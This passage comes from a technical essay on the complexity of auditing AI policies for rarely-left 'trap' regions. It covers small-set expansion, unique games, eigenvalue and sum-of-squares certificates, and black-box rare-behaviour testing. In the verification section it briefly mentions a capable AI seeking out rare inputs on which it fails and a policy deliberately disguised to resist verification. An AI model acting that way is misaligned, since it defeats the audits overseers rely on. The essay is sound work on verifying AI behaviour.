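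The hypothesis therefore rules out any constant approximation factor for expansion. A method that always came within a factor of 50 of the lowest expansion would find a region with expansion at most 0.5 in the first case, but no region has expansion that low in the second. For a larger factor, the same argument works with a smaller η.

Densest-k-subgraph is then just as hard. If every vertex has d neighbors, a set S of k vertices has dk edge ends, and a fraction 1 − φ(S) of them belong to edges inside S. The number of edges inside S is therefore

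e(S) = dk · (1 − φ(S))/2.

The best set has at least (1 − η)dk/2 edges in the first case and at most ηdk/2 in the second. These bounds differ by a factor of 99 for η = 0.01 and 999 for η = 0.001, so no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor. For this result, Manurangsi cites the "unique games conjecture with small-set expansion", which is equivalent to the hypothesis.

The hard cases may include policies whose whole state space consists of traps. In *Flows in High Degree Places*, Hershkowitz and Huang (2026) use a form of the hypothesis from a 2012 paper by Raghavendra, Steurer and Madhur Tulsiani, under which two kinds of graph are hard to tell apart. In one, the entire graph splits into small parts with few edges between them. In the other, many edges leave every set that contains a substantial share of the vertices but not nearly all of them. An auditor might therefore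 be unable to tell a policy that is almost always in some trap from one that has no traps, small or large.

### The link to unique games

A unique game is a graph-coloring problem with a rule on each edge. For each color at one end, the rule allows exactly one color at the other end. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You can choose a color for one vertex, let the rules determine the others, and try another color if two rules conflict. The problem may be much harder when even the best coloring breaks a few rules. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some coloring satisfies 99 percent of the rules from games in which no coloring satisfies more than 1 percent. He conjectured the same for any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

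A good coloring is a small region with low expansion in a chain whose states are pairs of a vertex and a color. At each step, the chain moves along a random edge and takes the color that edge's rule requires. With 1,000 colors, a coloring selects one pair in 1,000, so its relative size is 0.001. The chain leaves this region exactly when it crosses an edge whose rule the coloring breaks, so a coloring that satisfies 99 percent of the rules has an expansion of 0.01.

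A method for finding small regions of low expansion would not necessarily solve unique games. The original graph may already contain such a region, and its vertices with all their colors form another one, which gives no information about good colorings. Nobody has found a way around this obstacle for all graphs, so the unique games conjecture is not known to imply the small-set expansion hypothesis.

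Raghavendra and Steurer proved the opposite implication by turning the search for a small region into a game. A referee draws about 1/δ random vertices and moves each along a random edge. One player sees the original vertices and the other sees the new ones, both in shuffled order. Each picks a vertex, and they win if their picks are the two ends of the same move. If the graph has a region of relative size δ that the walk seldom leaves, both players can pick the vertex in that region. This works when exactly one drawn vertex lies there, which happens about 37 percent of the time, and further steps in the proof raise the success rate close to 100 percent. If every small set has high expansion, the players have no good way to coordinate. For example, if they agree to pick the vertex with the lowest number, a random step usually changes which vertex that is.

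A fast method for unique games would therefore also detect small regions of low expansion, so refuting the unique games conjecture would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis.

### The unique games proof of October 2026

OpenAI released a proof of this theorem on October 6, 2026, among 722 mathematical manuscripts. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarizes the theorem as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games with a fixed number of colors. If the formula is satisfiable, some coloring satisfies nearly all the rules, and otherwise every coloring satisfies only a tiny fraction of them. The fraction of rules violated in the first case and the fraction satisfied in the second can both be made as small as one likes.

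The hard part was encoding the colors so that a simple test accepts real colorings despite a little random noise and rejects everything else. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the new device as a decoder that works on a much larger hidden set of symbols. Noise rarely changes the decoder's output for an honest encoding, but it exposes dishonest ones. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, found the code completely unlike earlier ones.

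The conjecture is now a theorem. Aaronson noted the day after the release that the proof came with a Lean certificate, though apparently no human had yet understood it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a few Lean statements in the release had technical flaws that were easy to fix, and that others appeared to cover less than the corresponding papers. For unique games, however, Xie records that the Lean files cover the full statement. They also include a proof of the PCP theorem, a basic result on approximation that a paper would normally just cite. On October 20, *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (Szyfelbein and Dereniowski, 2026) still described the consequences as conditional on the proof being correct.

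Those consequences include results about boundaries that a policy seldom crosses. Suppose an auditor lists pairs of states that ought to be far apart, such as normal operation and various failures, and gives each pair a weight. The sparsest-cut problem is to find the boundary with the least traffic across it per unit of weight separated. As Szyfelbein and Dereniowski note, the unique games conjecture rules out approximating this problem within any constant factor, so that result now needs only P ≠ NP. They also cite a separate OpenAI proof that rules out some constant factor when all pairs have equal weight. That version is close to minimizing expansion over regions of any size up to half. Neither result covers regions of a small prescribed size.

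### The hypothesis is still open

The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no complexity results on the small-set expansion hypothesis, and later papers still assume the hypothesis. Hershkowitz and Huang, writing in November, call it a standard complexity assumption. They use it to show that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant approximation factor for a problem about routing all of a network's traffic through a tree. In *Two (2 + ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) need it to show that their approximation factor of about two is the best possible for choosing which links of a network an attacker should cut.

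In November, Karthik and Minzer refuted a different assumption about graphs. It concerns distinguishing two cases by whether some half of the vertices touches nearly every edge, and the graphs expand well on small sets in both cases. Refuting it therefore doesn't affect the hypothesis of Raghavendra and Steurer.

Szyfelbein and Dereniowski apply the hypothesis to dividing the whole state space into regions with little traffic between them, a task an auditor might well face. No region may contain more than a fixed share of the auditor's listed pairs of states. Under the hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a constant factor of the least possible traffic between regions, even if regions may somewhat exceed that share. With the same leeway, their algorithm achieves a factor on the order of √(log n). But the constant in their proof is at least 400, so the guarantee is uninformative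 unless the best division cuts less than 1/400 of all traffic.

### Sorting states by an eigenvector

The most common practical method starts by looking for a function that assigns each state a number and changes little from one step to the next. If the policy seldom leaves a region, the function that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside changes little in this way. Finding the best function with only those two values is hard, but finding the best function with arbitrary values is an eigenvalue problem, which computers solve quickly.

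The standard theory requires a reversible chain, one that makes each transition as often in one direction as in the other. Few policies produce such chains, since an agent that picks up a part and puts it down seldom does so in reverse. An auditor can average the chain with its time reversal, whose transition probabilities are

P*(s, s′) = w(s′) · P(s′, s)/w(s).

In the long run, a policy enters every region as often as it leaves it. The reversed chain therefore has the same expansion as the original for every region, and so does the average of the two. Stays of more than one step may differ, however, so the auditor should measure them on the original chain.

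Let λ₂ be the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaged chain; the largest is always 1. Cheeger's inequality, which Jeff Cheeger proved for curved surfaces and other mathematicians extended to graphs, bounds the lowest expansion φ of any region with a relative size of at most one half:

(1 − λ₂)/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2(1 − λ₂)).

The proof of the upper bound also gives an algorithm, the spectral sweep. It sorts the states by their values in the eigenvector for λ₂, cuts the list at every position, and keeps the cut whose smaller side has the lowest expansion. With n states, it checks only n − 1 cuts. Together, the two bounds imply that the sweep finds a region with an expansion of at most 2√φ, where φ is the expansion of the best region. If φ is 0.0001, the sweep finds a region with an expansion of at most 0.02. If φ is 0.01, the limit is 0.2. Once φ reaches 0.25, the limit is 1 or more, so it guarantees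 nothing.

The sweep may miss a small trap if the policy has large regions that it seldom leaves. Suppose a policy has two main routines, each taking up 49.5 percent of its steps, and switches between them with probability 0.0001 per step. A trap with an expansion of 0.001 takes up the remaining 1 percent. If the policy mixes quickly within each part, λ₂ is about 0.9998 and its eigenvector separates the two routines. The trap lies between them in the sorted list, so no cut isolates it. The next eigenvalue is about 0.9990, and a sweep over its eigenvector isolates the trap. An auditor should therefore sweep over several eigenvectors.

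Even if we find every eigenvalue close to 1, the policy may have no small trap. Suppose a policy's state consists of 20 independent switches, each of which flips with probability 0.01 per step. It has about a million states, and 20 of its eigenvalues equal 0.98. The states with one particular switch on make up half of the state space and have an expansion of 1 percent. Fixing ten switches gives a region with 1/1,024 of the states, but its expansion is 9.6 percent because any of the ten may flip. No region of this size has an expansion below 6.8 percent, by a standard inequality. The eigenvalues alone would not rule out a region of that size with an expansion of about 2 percent.

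### Guarantees for small regions

Raghavendra, Steurer and Prasad Tetali gave an algorithm for small regions in 2010. If some region of relative size δ has an expansion of φ, the algorithm finds one that is at most a constant factor larger and has an expansion on the order of

√(φ · log(1/δ)).

One algorithm uses semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming that assigns each state a vector instead of a number. The region it finds can be slightly larger than the target size. Nikhil Bansal and colleagues later gave an algorithm that finds a region whose expansion is within a factor on the order of √(log n · log(1/δ)) of the minimum, though this region can also be slightly larger than the target. For a million states and δ = 0.001, the factor is about 9.8 if the hidden constant is one.

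The table compares the two guarantees for that case, using natural logarithms and setting all hidden constants to one. The average length of a visit is in parentheses.

| Best region | Square-root guarantee | Multiplicative guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (10,000 steps) | 0.026 (38 steps) | 0.00098 (about 1,000 steps) |
| 0.001 (1,000 steps) | 0.083 (12 steps) | 0.0098 (about 100 steps) |
| 0.01 (100 steps) | 0.26 (4 steps) | 0.098 (10 steps) |
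| 0.1 (10 steps) | 0.83 (1.2 steps) | 0.98 (1 step) |

If the policy has a region that it leaves only once in 10,000 steps, the auditor is sure to find a region where the policy stays for about 1,000 steps per visit. If the best region has an expansion of 0.1, the guarantees are almost empty, since the policy may leave the region found on nearly every step. In practice the hidden constants are larger than one, so the guarantees become almost empty at an expansion below 0.1.

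The square-root guarantee also limits where the hypothesis can apply. The algorithm can tell the hypothesis's two cases apart unless √(η · log(1/δ)) is at least about 1 − η. With a constant of one, η = 0.01 requires δ to be below about e⁻⁹⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁴³, and a chain needs more than 10⁴² states to have a region that small. For a chain with a million equally frequent states, η must be at least about 0.06, and for one with 10¹⁴ states at least about 0.03. The hypothesis therefore doesn't rule out an auditor detecting a region with an expansion of 0.001 in a table of a million states.

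Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for the regions it applies to, no polynomial-time algorithm improves on the square-root guarantee by more than a constant factor for all φ and δ. The multiplicative guarantee doesn't contradict this, because its factor grows with the number of states.

### Searching from inside a region

An auditor who already knows one state in a trap can find the rest without examining the whole state space. Runs of fewer than 1/φ steps from a typical trap state mostly stay inside the trap, so they mostly end at trap states. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed this idea into a method called local clustering. It computes the probability that a short random walk ends at each state s, sorts the states by that probability divided by w(s), and sweeps over the sorted list as before.

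Suppose a policy has 10¹⁴ states, of which 1,000 equally frequent ones form a trap with an expansion of 0.001. The auditor starts 10,000 runs of 100 steps each from a typical trap state. On average, at least 90 percent of the runs never leave the trap. If 100 steps are enough to spread the runs evenly over the trap, about nine or more runs end in each trap state. Runs that escape end in many different places, so few states outside the trap are the endpoint of more than one run. If the auditor keeps every state where at least two runs ended, the resulting region should contain all but about one of the 1,000 trap states. The search takes one million simulation steps.

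For reversible chains, versions of this method have a guarantee on the order of √φ times a logarithmic factor, provided the starting state is in a suitable subset containing at least half of the region. The running time depends mainly on the region's size and φ, and only weakly on the total number of states.

The method needs a starting state, which a log of ordinary runs may provide. If 0.3 percent of runs enter the trap, a log of 1,000 runs has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one that did. The auditor can then start new runs from the last states of each logged run and look for unusually many repeated states. But this requires a simulator that can start in a chosen state, and it fails if no logged run entered the trap.

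### An algorithm in subexponential time

Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer showed in 2010 that small-set expansion is probably easier than most NP-hard problems. Their algorithm takes a graph with n vertices in which some set of relative size δ has an expansion of at most εᶜ, for a fixed constant c. It returns a set of at most that size with an expansion of at most ε, in time

exp(n^ε/δ), up to constants in the exponent.

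The algorithm counts the eigenvalues close to 1. Suppose only a few are above 1 − η, where η is now a threshold that the algorithm chooses. If S has expansion φ, then the function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere is almost a combination of their eigenvectors, with at most a fraction φ/η of its squared length left over. With φ = 0.001 and η = 0.1, that is 1 percent. The algorithm can therefore try a fine grid of combinations and turn each into a set by keeping the vertices with large values. The number of combinations is exponential in the number of eigenvectors but not in the number of vertices.

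If there are many such eigenvalues, the algorithm doesn't need the grid. A vertex's return probability is the chance that a walk starting there is back there after t steps. Summed over all vertices, these probabilities equal the sum of λᵗ over all eigenvalues λ. Suppose a graph has a million vertices and 1,000 eigenvalues of at least 0.99. After 230 steps, each of these eigenvalues contributes at least 0.099 to the sum. The total is therefore at least 99, so some vertex has a return probability of at least 99 in a million, compared with one in a million if the walk had spread evenly. The walk from that vertex is still concentrated on a small part of the graph, and a local search from there finds a small set with low expansion.

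Karthik and Minzer used the same idea against a weakened form of the assumption they refuted. Graphs that expand well enough on small sets have at most about √n large eigenvalues, which gives an algorithm that runs in about 2^(√n) time.

The algorithm of Arora, Barak and Steurer is impractical for audits. For a million states, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the exponent n^ε/δ is about 400, so the algorithm would take about 10¹⁷³ steps even if the constants were one. Trying every region of 10,000 states would take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps.

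The same three researchers use a similar algorithm to solve unique games, which can be compared with 3-SAT. Brunner and colleagues use the power index, the smallest power α for which an algorithm runs in about 2^(Lᵅ) steps on inputs of length L. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the index of satisfiability is 1. The index is close to zero for unique games in which some coloring satisfies nearly all the rules, and it falls further as the share of broken rules shrinks.

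These facts are compatible with the NP-hardness of unique games because the reduction from 3-SAT can produce very large games. If the index of a type of game is at most 0.1 and the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, the game's size must be at least about the tenth power of the formula's size. A formula of size 1,000 would become a game of size 10³⁰. The same applies to any future proof of the small-set expansion hypothesis. It would show that no polynomial-time method works in general, but it might have little relevance to chains small enough to write down.

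### Long-lived states of molecules

Researchers in molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of moving atoms, routinely look for regions that a chain seldom leaves. For example, a protein vibrates within one folded shape for a long time before it changes to another. There are far too many possible atomic positions to list, so researchers group similar positions into a few hundred or thousand states and count how often simulations move from one state to another within a fixed interval. The result is a Markov chain called a Markov state model.

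The eigenvalues of this chain give the timescales of its slowest changes. For an interval of τ, an eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time of −τ/ln λ. If τ is 10 nanoseconds, an eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to about 1,000 nanoseconds and one of 0.5 to about 14. If one eigenvalue besides the largest is 0.99 and all others are below 0.5, the molecule has two long-lived shapes. Grouping the states by their values in the eigenvector for 0.99 then shows which states belong to each shape.

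Vincent Voelz and colleagues applied such a model in 2010 to NTL9, a protein fragment that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. Each simulation lasted at most about 40 microseconds, so only a few showed a complete folding event. They combined many simulations into a chain of 2,000 states to study the whole process. An auditor could likewise combine many short runs to find a trap whose average visit is longer than any single run.

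This is good evidence that spectral methods work on large real systems, but molecules are easier to analyze this way than policies. The laws of physics make their chains reversible at equilibrium. Energy barriers often make the slow changes many times slower than all others, so expansion is very low and the guarantees are strong. Researchers also know which features of a molecule are likely to matter for grouping its positions, such as the distances between atoms, while an auditor may not know which features matter for a policy. If a grouping puts states of a trap together with ordinary states, the policy seems to leave the trap much sooner than it does, and the eigenvalue that would reveal the trap may be hard to distinguish from the others.

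## Proving that no concentrated region was missed

An auditor can prove that a trap exists by listing its states, since anyone can then measure how often the policy leaves them. A search that finds no trap may have missed one, so ruling out traps requires a certificate that covers every region of the given size. Fast methods can often produce such a certificate, but the bounds they prove may be far from the true values.

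### Why absence may have no short proof

The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof. Deciding whether every region of k states captures at most a share c of runs is in coNP, because a single region that captures more proves that the answer is no. The problem is also coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. This can be shown using the clique problem, which, as Tinguely and van der Heijden note, is to decide whether the densest k vertices of a graph are all neighbors. Runs can trace the edges of a graph, so a proof that no k states capture k(k − 1)/2 edges is a proof that the graph has no clique of size k.

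If NP and coNP are different classes, some policies without a concentrated region have no short proof that they lack one. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question.

The small-set expansion hypothesis would extend this to policies that are far from having a trap. Luo and colleagues state it for weighted graphs, which covers any policy whose transition probabilities are the same in both directions. If the hypothesis is true and NP differs from coNP, then for some region size, there are policies that leave every region of that size with a probability of at least 99 percent per step, yet have no short proof that they lack a region with an expansion of 1 percent.

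Nobody has proved a comparable result for captured mass. Approximating densest-k-subgraph even to within a factor of 1.001 is not known to be NP-hard, so every graph might have a short proof that bounds the density of its densest k-vertex subgraph to within 0.1 percent.

Practical methods give less than a complete answer. *Limits of Efficient Algorithms in the Worst and Average Cases* (Nagda, 2026) defines certification for random inputs so that the algorithm may fail on some inputs, but its statement must be true of every input it accepts. A certificate for a policy is then a bound that always holds, and it is more useful the closer it is to the true value.

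### A bound from the price per state

The minimum-cut method that charges a price μ for each state also provides a certificate. Let M be the largest value, over all regions, of the captured mass minus the total price. Since no region exceeds M, every region of k states satisfies

captured mass ≤ M + μk.

A second auditor can check this bound without trusting the algorithm. The flow that accompanies the minimum cut divides each run's weight among the states in that run, so that no state receives more than μ. Some weight may be left unassigned, and across all runs it totals M. The runs inside a region of k states have at most μk of assigned weight and M of unassigned weight, so the region captures at most M + μk.

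For the policy with one hub, 100 endings and ten two-state routes, the auditor counts only the states after the start. With a limit of 2.5 percent per state, the auditor can split each route's 5 percent evenly between its two states and assign each ending's 0.5 percent to the ending itself. This assigns all the runs, so no ten states capture more than 25 percent of them. Five complete routes contain ten states and capture exactly 25 percent, so the bound can't be improved.

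Regions of other sizes need a different penalty per state. At a penalty of 0.495 percent, the hub and its endings can absorb all of their own runs, but 40.1 percent of the total weight remains unassigned on the routes. The bound for 61 states is therefore 40.1 + 61 × 0.495 = 70.3 percent, while the best region captures 70 percent. In general, the bound is exact at the sizes of the regions that the minimum cut selects. Between two such sizes, the best available bound follows a straight line, even if the true maximum lies well below it.

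This becomes a problem when the cut selects either everything or nothing. In a graph where every state has the same number of neighbors, the method may prove only that any k of the n states capture at most k/n of the runs. For 1,000 of a million states with 1,000 neighbors each, that limit is 0.1 percent, or 500,000 edges. The certificate rules out a group of 1,000 states that captures 1 percent of the runs, but it can't rule out the hidden group of 16,000 edges from the earlier example.

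If all runs have two steps, the auditor can quickly get a slightly weaker certificate. The lowest price at which M is zero equals the highest density of any subgraph. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) approximates this density in time proportional to the size of the graph. If the error is 10 percent, dividing the result by 0.9 gives a valid price.

A price certificate needs only logged runs, but its bound must allow for sampling error. With 277,000 runs, adding five percentage points to the bound makes it hold for the policy itself, with 99 percent confidence, across all regions of up to 100 states among a million.

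### A bound from the second eigenvalue

For traps, the simplest certificate uses λ₂, the averaged chain's second-largest eigenvalue. Every region S of relative size δ satisfies

φ(S) ≥ (1 − λ₂)(1 − δ).

To see why, take the function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Its average is δ, and so is the average of its square. It therefore consists of a constant part with squared length δ² and a remainder with squared length δ − δ² = δ(1 − δ). A step of the chain leaves the constant part unchanged and multiplies the remainder's contribution by at most λ₂. The probability that two successive states both lie in S is thus at most δ² + λ₂δ(1 − δ). Dividing this by δ gives an upper bound on the probability of staying in S, and subtracting that from one gives the lower bound on the probability of leaving.

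In a large random graph where every vertex has d neighbors, λ₂ is close to 2√(d − 1)/d. For d = 100 this is 0.199, so every region with 1 percent of the states has an expansion of at least about 0.801 · 0.99 = 0.79.

The true minimum expansion is higher. A random region of this size has an expansion of 0.99, because about one neighbor in 100 lies inside it. Connected regions keep the walk inside slightly more often, because a connected region of k vertices has at least k − 1 internal edges, which lowers its expansion to about 0.98 or less. The minimum is almost certainly above 0.915, which follows from comparing the number of regions with the chance that a given region has unusually many internal edges.

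This gap matters little to an auditor looking for traps. The certificate proves that an average visit to any such region lasts at most 1.3 steps, and the true maximum is about 1.1. But the certificate is far less useful for a policy with large, separate routines. In the earlier example with two main routines, λ₂ was 0.9998, so the certified expansion is only 0.0002. That policy has a trap with an expansion of 0.001, but the bound would be the same without the trap.

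The auditor also needs the full transition table. A table estimated from logged runs omits any trap that no run has entered, so the auditor can't use its eigenvalues to prove anything about the missing states.

Using walks of more than one step can improve bounds of this type. Nagda studied certificates for the sizes of the largest cut and the largest independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) in random graphs where each vertex has a few neighbors, such as three or four. Linear programs that use correlations along longer walks improved on the basic eigenvalue bound and nearly reached the limit set by graphs that look random but have unusually large cuts or independent sets.

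### Small regions as spiky functions

The eigenvalue bound hardly depends on the size of the region, so it is no stronger when only large regions have low expansion. In *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*, Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2012) showed how to use the size. As in the subexponential algorithm, if a region is seldom left, the function that is 1 on it and 0 elsewhere is close to a combination of eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. This function is very spiky when the region is small, so the auditor can rule out small traps by proving that no combination of those eigenvectors is spiky.

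The ratio ‖f‖₄/‖f‖₂ measures how spiky a function f is, where ‖f‖ₚ is the p-th root of the average of |f|ᵖ over all states. The ratio is 1 for a function that is 1 or −1 at every state. For a function that is 1 on a region containing a fraction δ of the states and 0 elsewhere, the ratio is δ^(−1/4), which is about 3.2 for 1 percent of the states and 10 for one state in 10,000. The 2-to-4 norm of a set of combinations is the largest ratio for any combination in the set.

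Let C be the 2-to-4 norm for the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least λ. Barak and colleagues prove, for graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbors, that every region of relative size at most δ satisfies

φ(S) ≥ 1 − λ − C²√δ.

They also prove a converse, that C can't be very large if all small regions have expansion close enough to one. Keeping track of one more factor in their argument gives the slightly better bound (1 − λ)(1 − C²√δ).

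For the earlier policy with 20 independent switches, the eigenvalue bound gives an expansion of only 2 percent for regions with 1/1,024 of the states. Now take all combinations of eigenvectors that depend on at most two switches. For these, C² is at most 9, and every other eigenvalue is at most 0.941. The new bound is

0.059 · (1 − 9/32) ≈ 0.042.

It proves that an average visit lasts at most 24 steps instead of 50. The true minimum expansion is between 6.8 and 9.6 percent.

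For an arbitrary policy, C is hard to compute. Barak and colleagues' algorithm takes time exponential in the square root of the number of eigenvectors in the combination. A polynomial-time method that always distinguished small values of C from somewhat larger ones would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm, and Applications* (2026) improves the approximation factors for the general problem, but this certificate needs a constant-factor approximation.

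Barak and colleagues also derived hardness from the exponential time hypothesis, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since refuted. But Barak and colleagues showed that a weaker assumption also rules out good approximations in polynomial time. It assumes that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(√n) time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The algorithms that refuted the hypothesis are much slower than that, so the hardness result still holds under the weaker assumption.

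### Sum-of-squares certificates

Semidefinite programming is a general way to produce certificates. We can describe a region by assigning 1 to each state inside it and 0 to each state outside. The semidefinite program replaces these numbers with vectors. Every real region is still a permitted solution, so the program's maximum is an upper bound on the concentration in any region.

The corresponding proof writes the difference between the bound and the true quantity as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The eigenvalue bound for dense subgraphs is the simplest case. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix A, then

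λ · Σ x(s)² − Σ A(s, t) x(s) x(t)

is a sum of squares of linear expressions. For a region of k states the first sum is k, and the second counts every internal edge twice, which gives the earlier limit of λk/2 edges.

Higher levels of the sum-of-squares method allow squared expressions of higher degree, up to a chosen degree D, and take about n^(O(D)) time. They quickly become impractical, since even a degree-four certificate uses a matrix with roughly one row for every pair of states, or 500 billion rows for a million states.

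Even these higher levels can't certify that an ordinary random graph has no moderately dense group. In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph*, Jones, Potechin and colleagues (2023) studied a random graph with n vertices in which each pair is linked with probability 1/√n. For sets of √n vertices, the method's upper bound exceeds the true maximum density by a factor of about n^(1/4−ε), for any ε > 0. This holds even when D is a small power of n, which makes the running time more than polynomial.

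For a million states, this is the earlier case of 1,000 states in a graph of average degree 1,000. If the limiting values held at this size, the method couldn't rule out a group of 1,000 states with about 16,000 edges. That is only about three times the 5,400 edges that a counting argument shows almost certainly no group of 1,000 states in such a graph exceeds. The ratio approaches n^(1/4) in much larger graphs, where logarithmic factors matter less.

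The theorem needs no assumption such as P ≠ NP, so it would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. It limits only one family of methods, but that family is broad. Jones and colleagues note that it includes the best known algorithm for densest-k-subgraph. Their result also covers only groups of up to √n states. For larger groups, even simple eigenvalue methods can do better than the theory of log-densities predicts.

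We should expect such gaps more generally, because certifying that a graph has no dense group is at least as hard as detecting one planted in a random graph. A fast method that usually certified random graphs as free of dense groups would also distinguish them from graphs with a planted group, which it could never certify. So if no fast test can distinguish the two, no such method exists.

Cliques show how large the loss may be. Without a planted clique, the earlier million-vertex random graph has no clique larger than about 33 vertices. Under the usual planted-clique conjecture, fast algorithms can prove only that it has none larger than roughly 1,000 vertices.

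Sum-of-squares proofs do succeed on some structured problems. Barak and colleagues found that a fixed degree was enough for the unique games that weaker relaxations had failed to solve, and suggested that the method might disprove the unique games conjecture. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture rules this out unless P = NP. As Aaronson explains, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a semidefinite relaxation. One example in the *OpenAI Math Collection* is dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. No theorem of this kind covers densest-k-subgraph.

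### General results on verifying alignment

Several authors have argued from complexity theory that nobody can verify the safety of a capable AI system. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs a policy that reads m bits, one for each variable, and acts safely exactly when those values make the formula true. The policy is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is true for every assignment, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

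This requires policies that can compute any formula. Yao's definition of expressiveness is too weak because it covers arbitrary behavior on only m inputs, while m bits have 2ᵐ possible values. Neural networks can easily meet the stronger requirement, since they can reproduce a formula one logical operation at a time.

The tolerance for errors is a more serious restriction. Yao's proof works only if the permitted error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, less than the weight of a single input. Yao nevertheless argues that verifying a limit of one error in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. At that tolerance, the proof applies only to policies with at most 29 input bits, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs. For more complex policies, the auditor can test random inputs. If about 4.6 billion of them produce no failure, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that the error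 rate is below one in a billion. Deciding whether a rate is just above or just below the limit may still be hard, but few auditors need to do that.

Yao replies to such objections that good behavior in average cases is little reassurance, since a capable system may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails. This is a good reason to distrust tests on random inputs, but it doesn't show that the system's policy is among those that are hard to verify. A developer or an AI system could make a policy hard to verify by deliberately disguising it.

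*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and argues that verification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in any amount of time. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Another part uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

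Neither theorem applies to one policy with a finite transition table. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify any single finite system, but notes that it may take far too long, as with the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no method can be fast, always correct, and always able to give an answer. The price and eigenvalue certificates are consistent with this, because they are fast and correct but sometimes too weak to answer the auditor's question.

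Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in advance whether a safety property will survive arbitrary self-modification. Certificates can still survive limited changes, because an update raises the captured mass of any region by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over runs. Runs of the policy with the hub have two steps, so if each next-state distribution changes by at most 0.01 in total variation, the bound for ten states rises from 25 to at most 27 percent.

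Both papers ask whether a policy ever behaves unsafely, which is a separate question from whether its behavior concentrates. Given the policy's full table and a list of unsafe actions, an auditor can check for unsafe behavior by reading every row, but ruling out a concentrated region is coNP-complete. Runs alone provide enough data to bound the captured mass of every small region, but they can't rule out an unsafe action in a state that runs almost never reach. Neither answer determines the other, since a policy can do harm in every state without having a concentrated region, or have a small SafeZone and be harmless throughout.

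Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but notes that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Model checking against a common type of specification is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than NP-complete. Yet Yao acknowledges that engineers have used it successfully on hardware and software for decades. Verifying simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, but Yao cites promising results for specific, bounded problems.

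The shape of a policy's chain can make it easy to prove that no concentrated region was missed. For the 64-state robot arm, whose chain is a tree, the exact calculation that finds the best region of 14 states also proves that no region of 13 states captures half the runs. A developer who needs such proofs could restrict a policy to chains of this kind, though the policy could then do less.

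## Finding a rare deviation when the policy can only be queried

An outside auditor often can't see the policy's transition table or internals, and can only put the policy in a chosen state and observe what it does. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this black-box access. They argue that every auditor should have at least this much, partly because it reveals no trade secrets and the same test still works after a developer redesigns the system. Here the auditor lacks information, not computing power, so lower bounds on the number of queries need no assumption such as P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis did not affect them.

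### Waiting for a rare behavior to occur

Suppose a behavior occurs in a share q of runs. The chance that m independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−qm). To keep this chance below λ, it is enough to make

m = ln(1/λ)/q

runs. For q = 10⁻⁴ and 95 percent confidence, this gives about 30,000 runs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out the numbers for a behavior ten times as frequent: 2,996 runs for 95 percent confidence and 4,606 for 99 percent. If the auditor makes 30,000 runs and sees nothing, the behavior probably occurs in fewer than one run in 10,000. A system that makes a million runs a day could still show it almost 100 times a day.

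An auditor who can see output probabilities can sometimes forecast a behavior before it occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each test question, the probability that a language model's answer would show an unwanted behavior. The highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and its logarithm followed a power law. Suppose one question in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. The logarithm halves over that factor of ten, so it should halve again over each further factor of ten. One question in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 3 percent, and one in 100,000 at least 18 percent. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of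 ten of the true value.

This method works only if rare failures are the extreme end of a tendency that also appears in the policy's responses to ordinary questions. If a policy misbehaves on a single input and is certain to behave normally on all others, the method has nothing to extrapolate from.

### Many policies with the same reward

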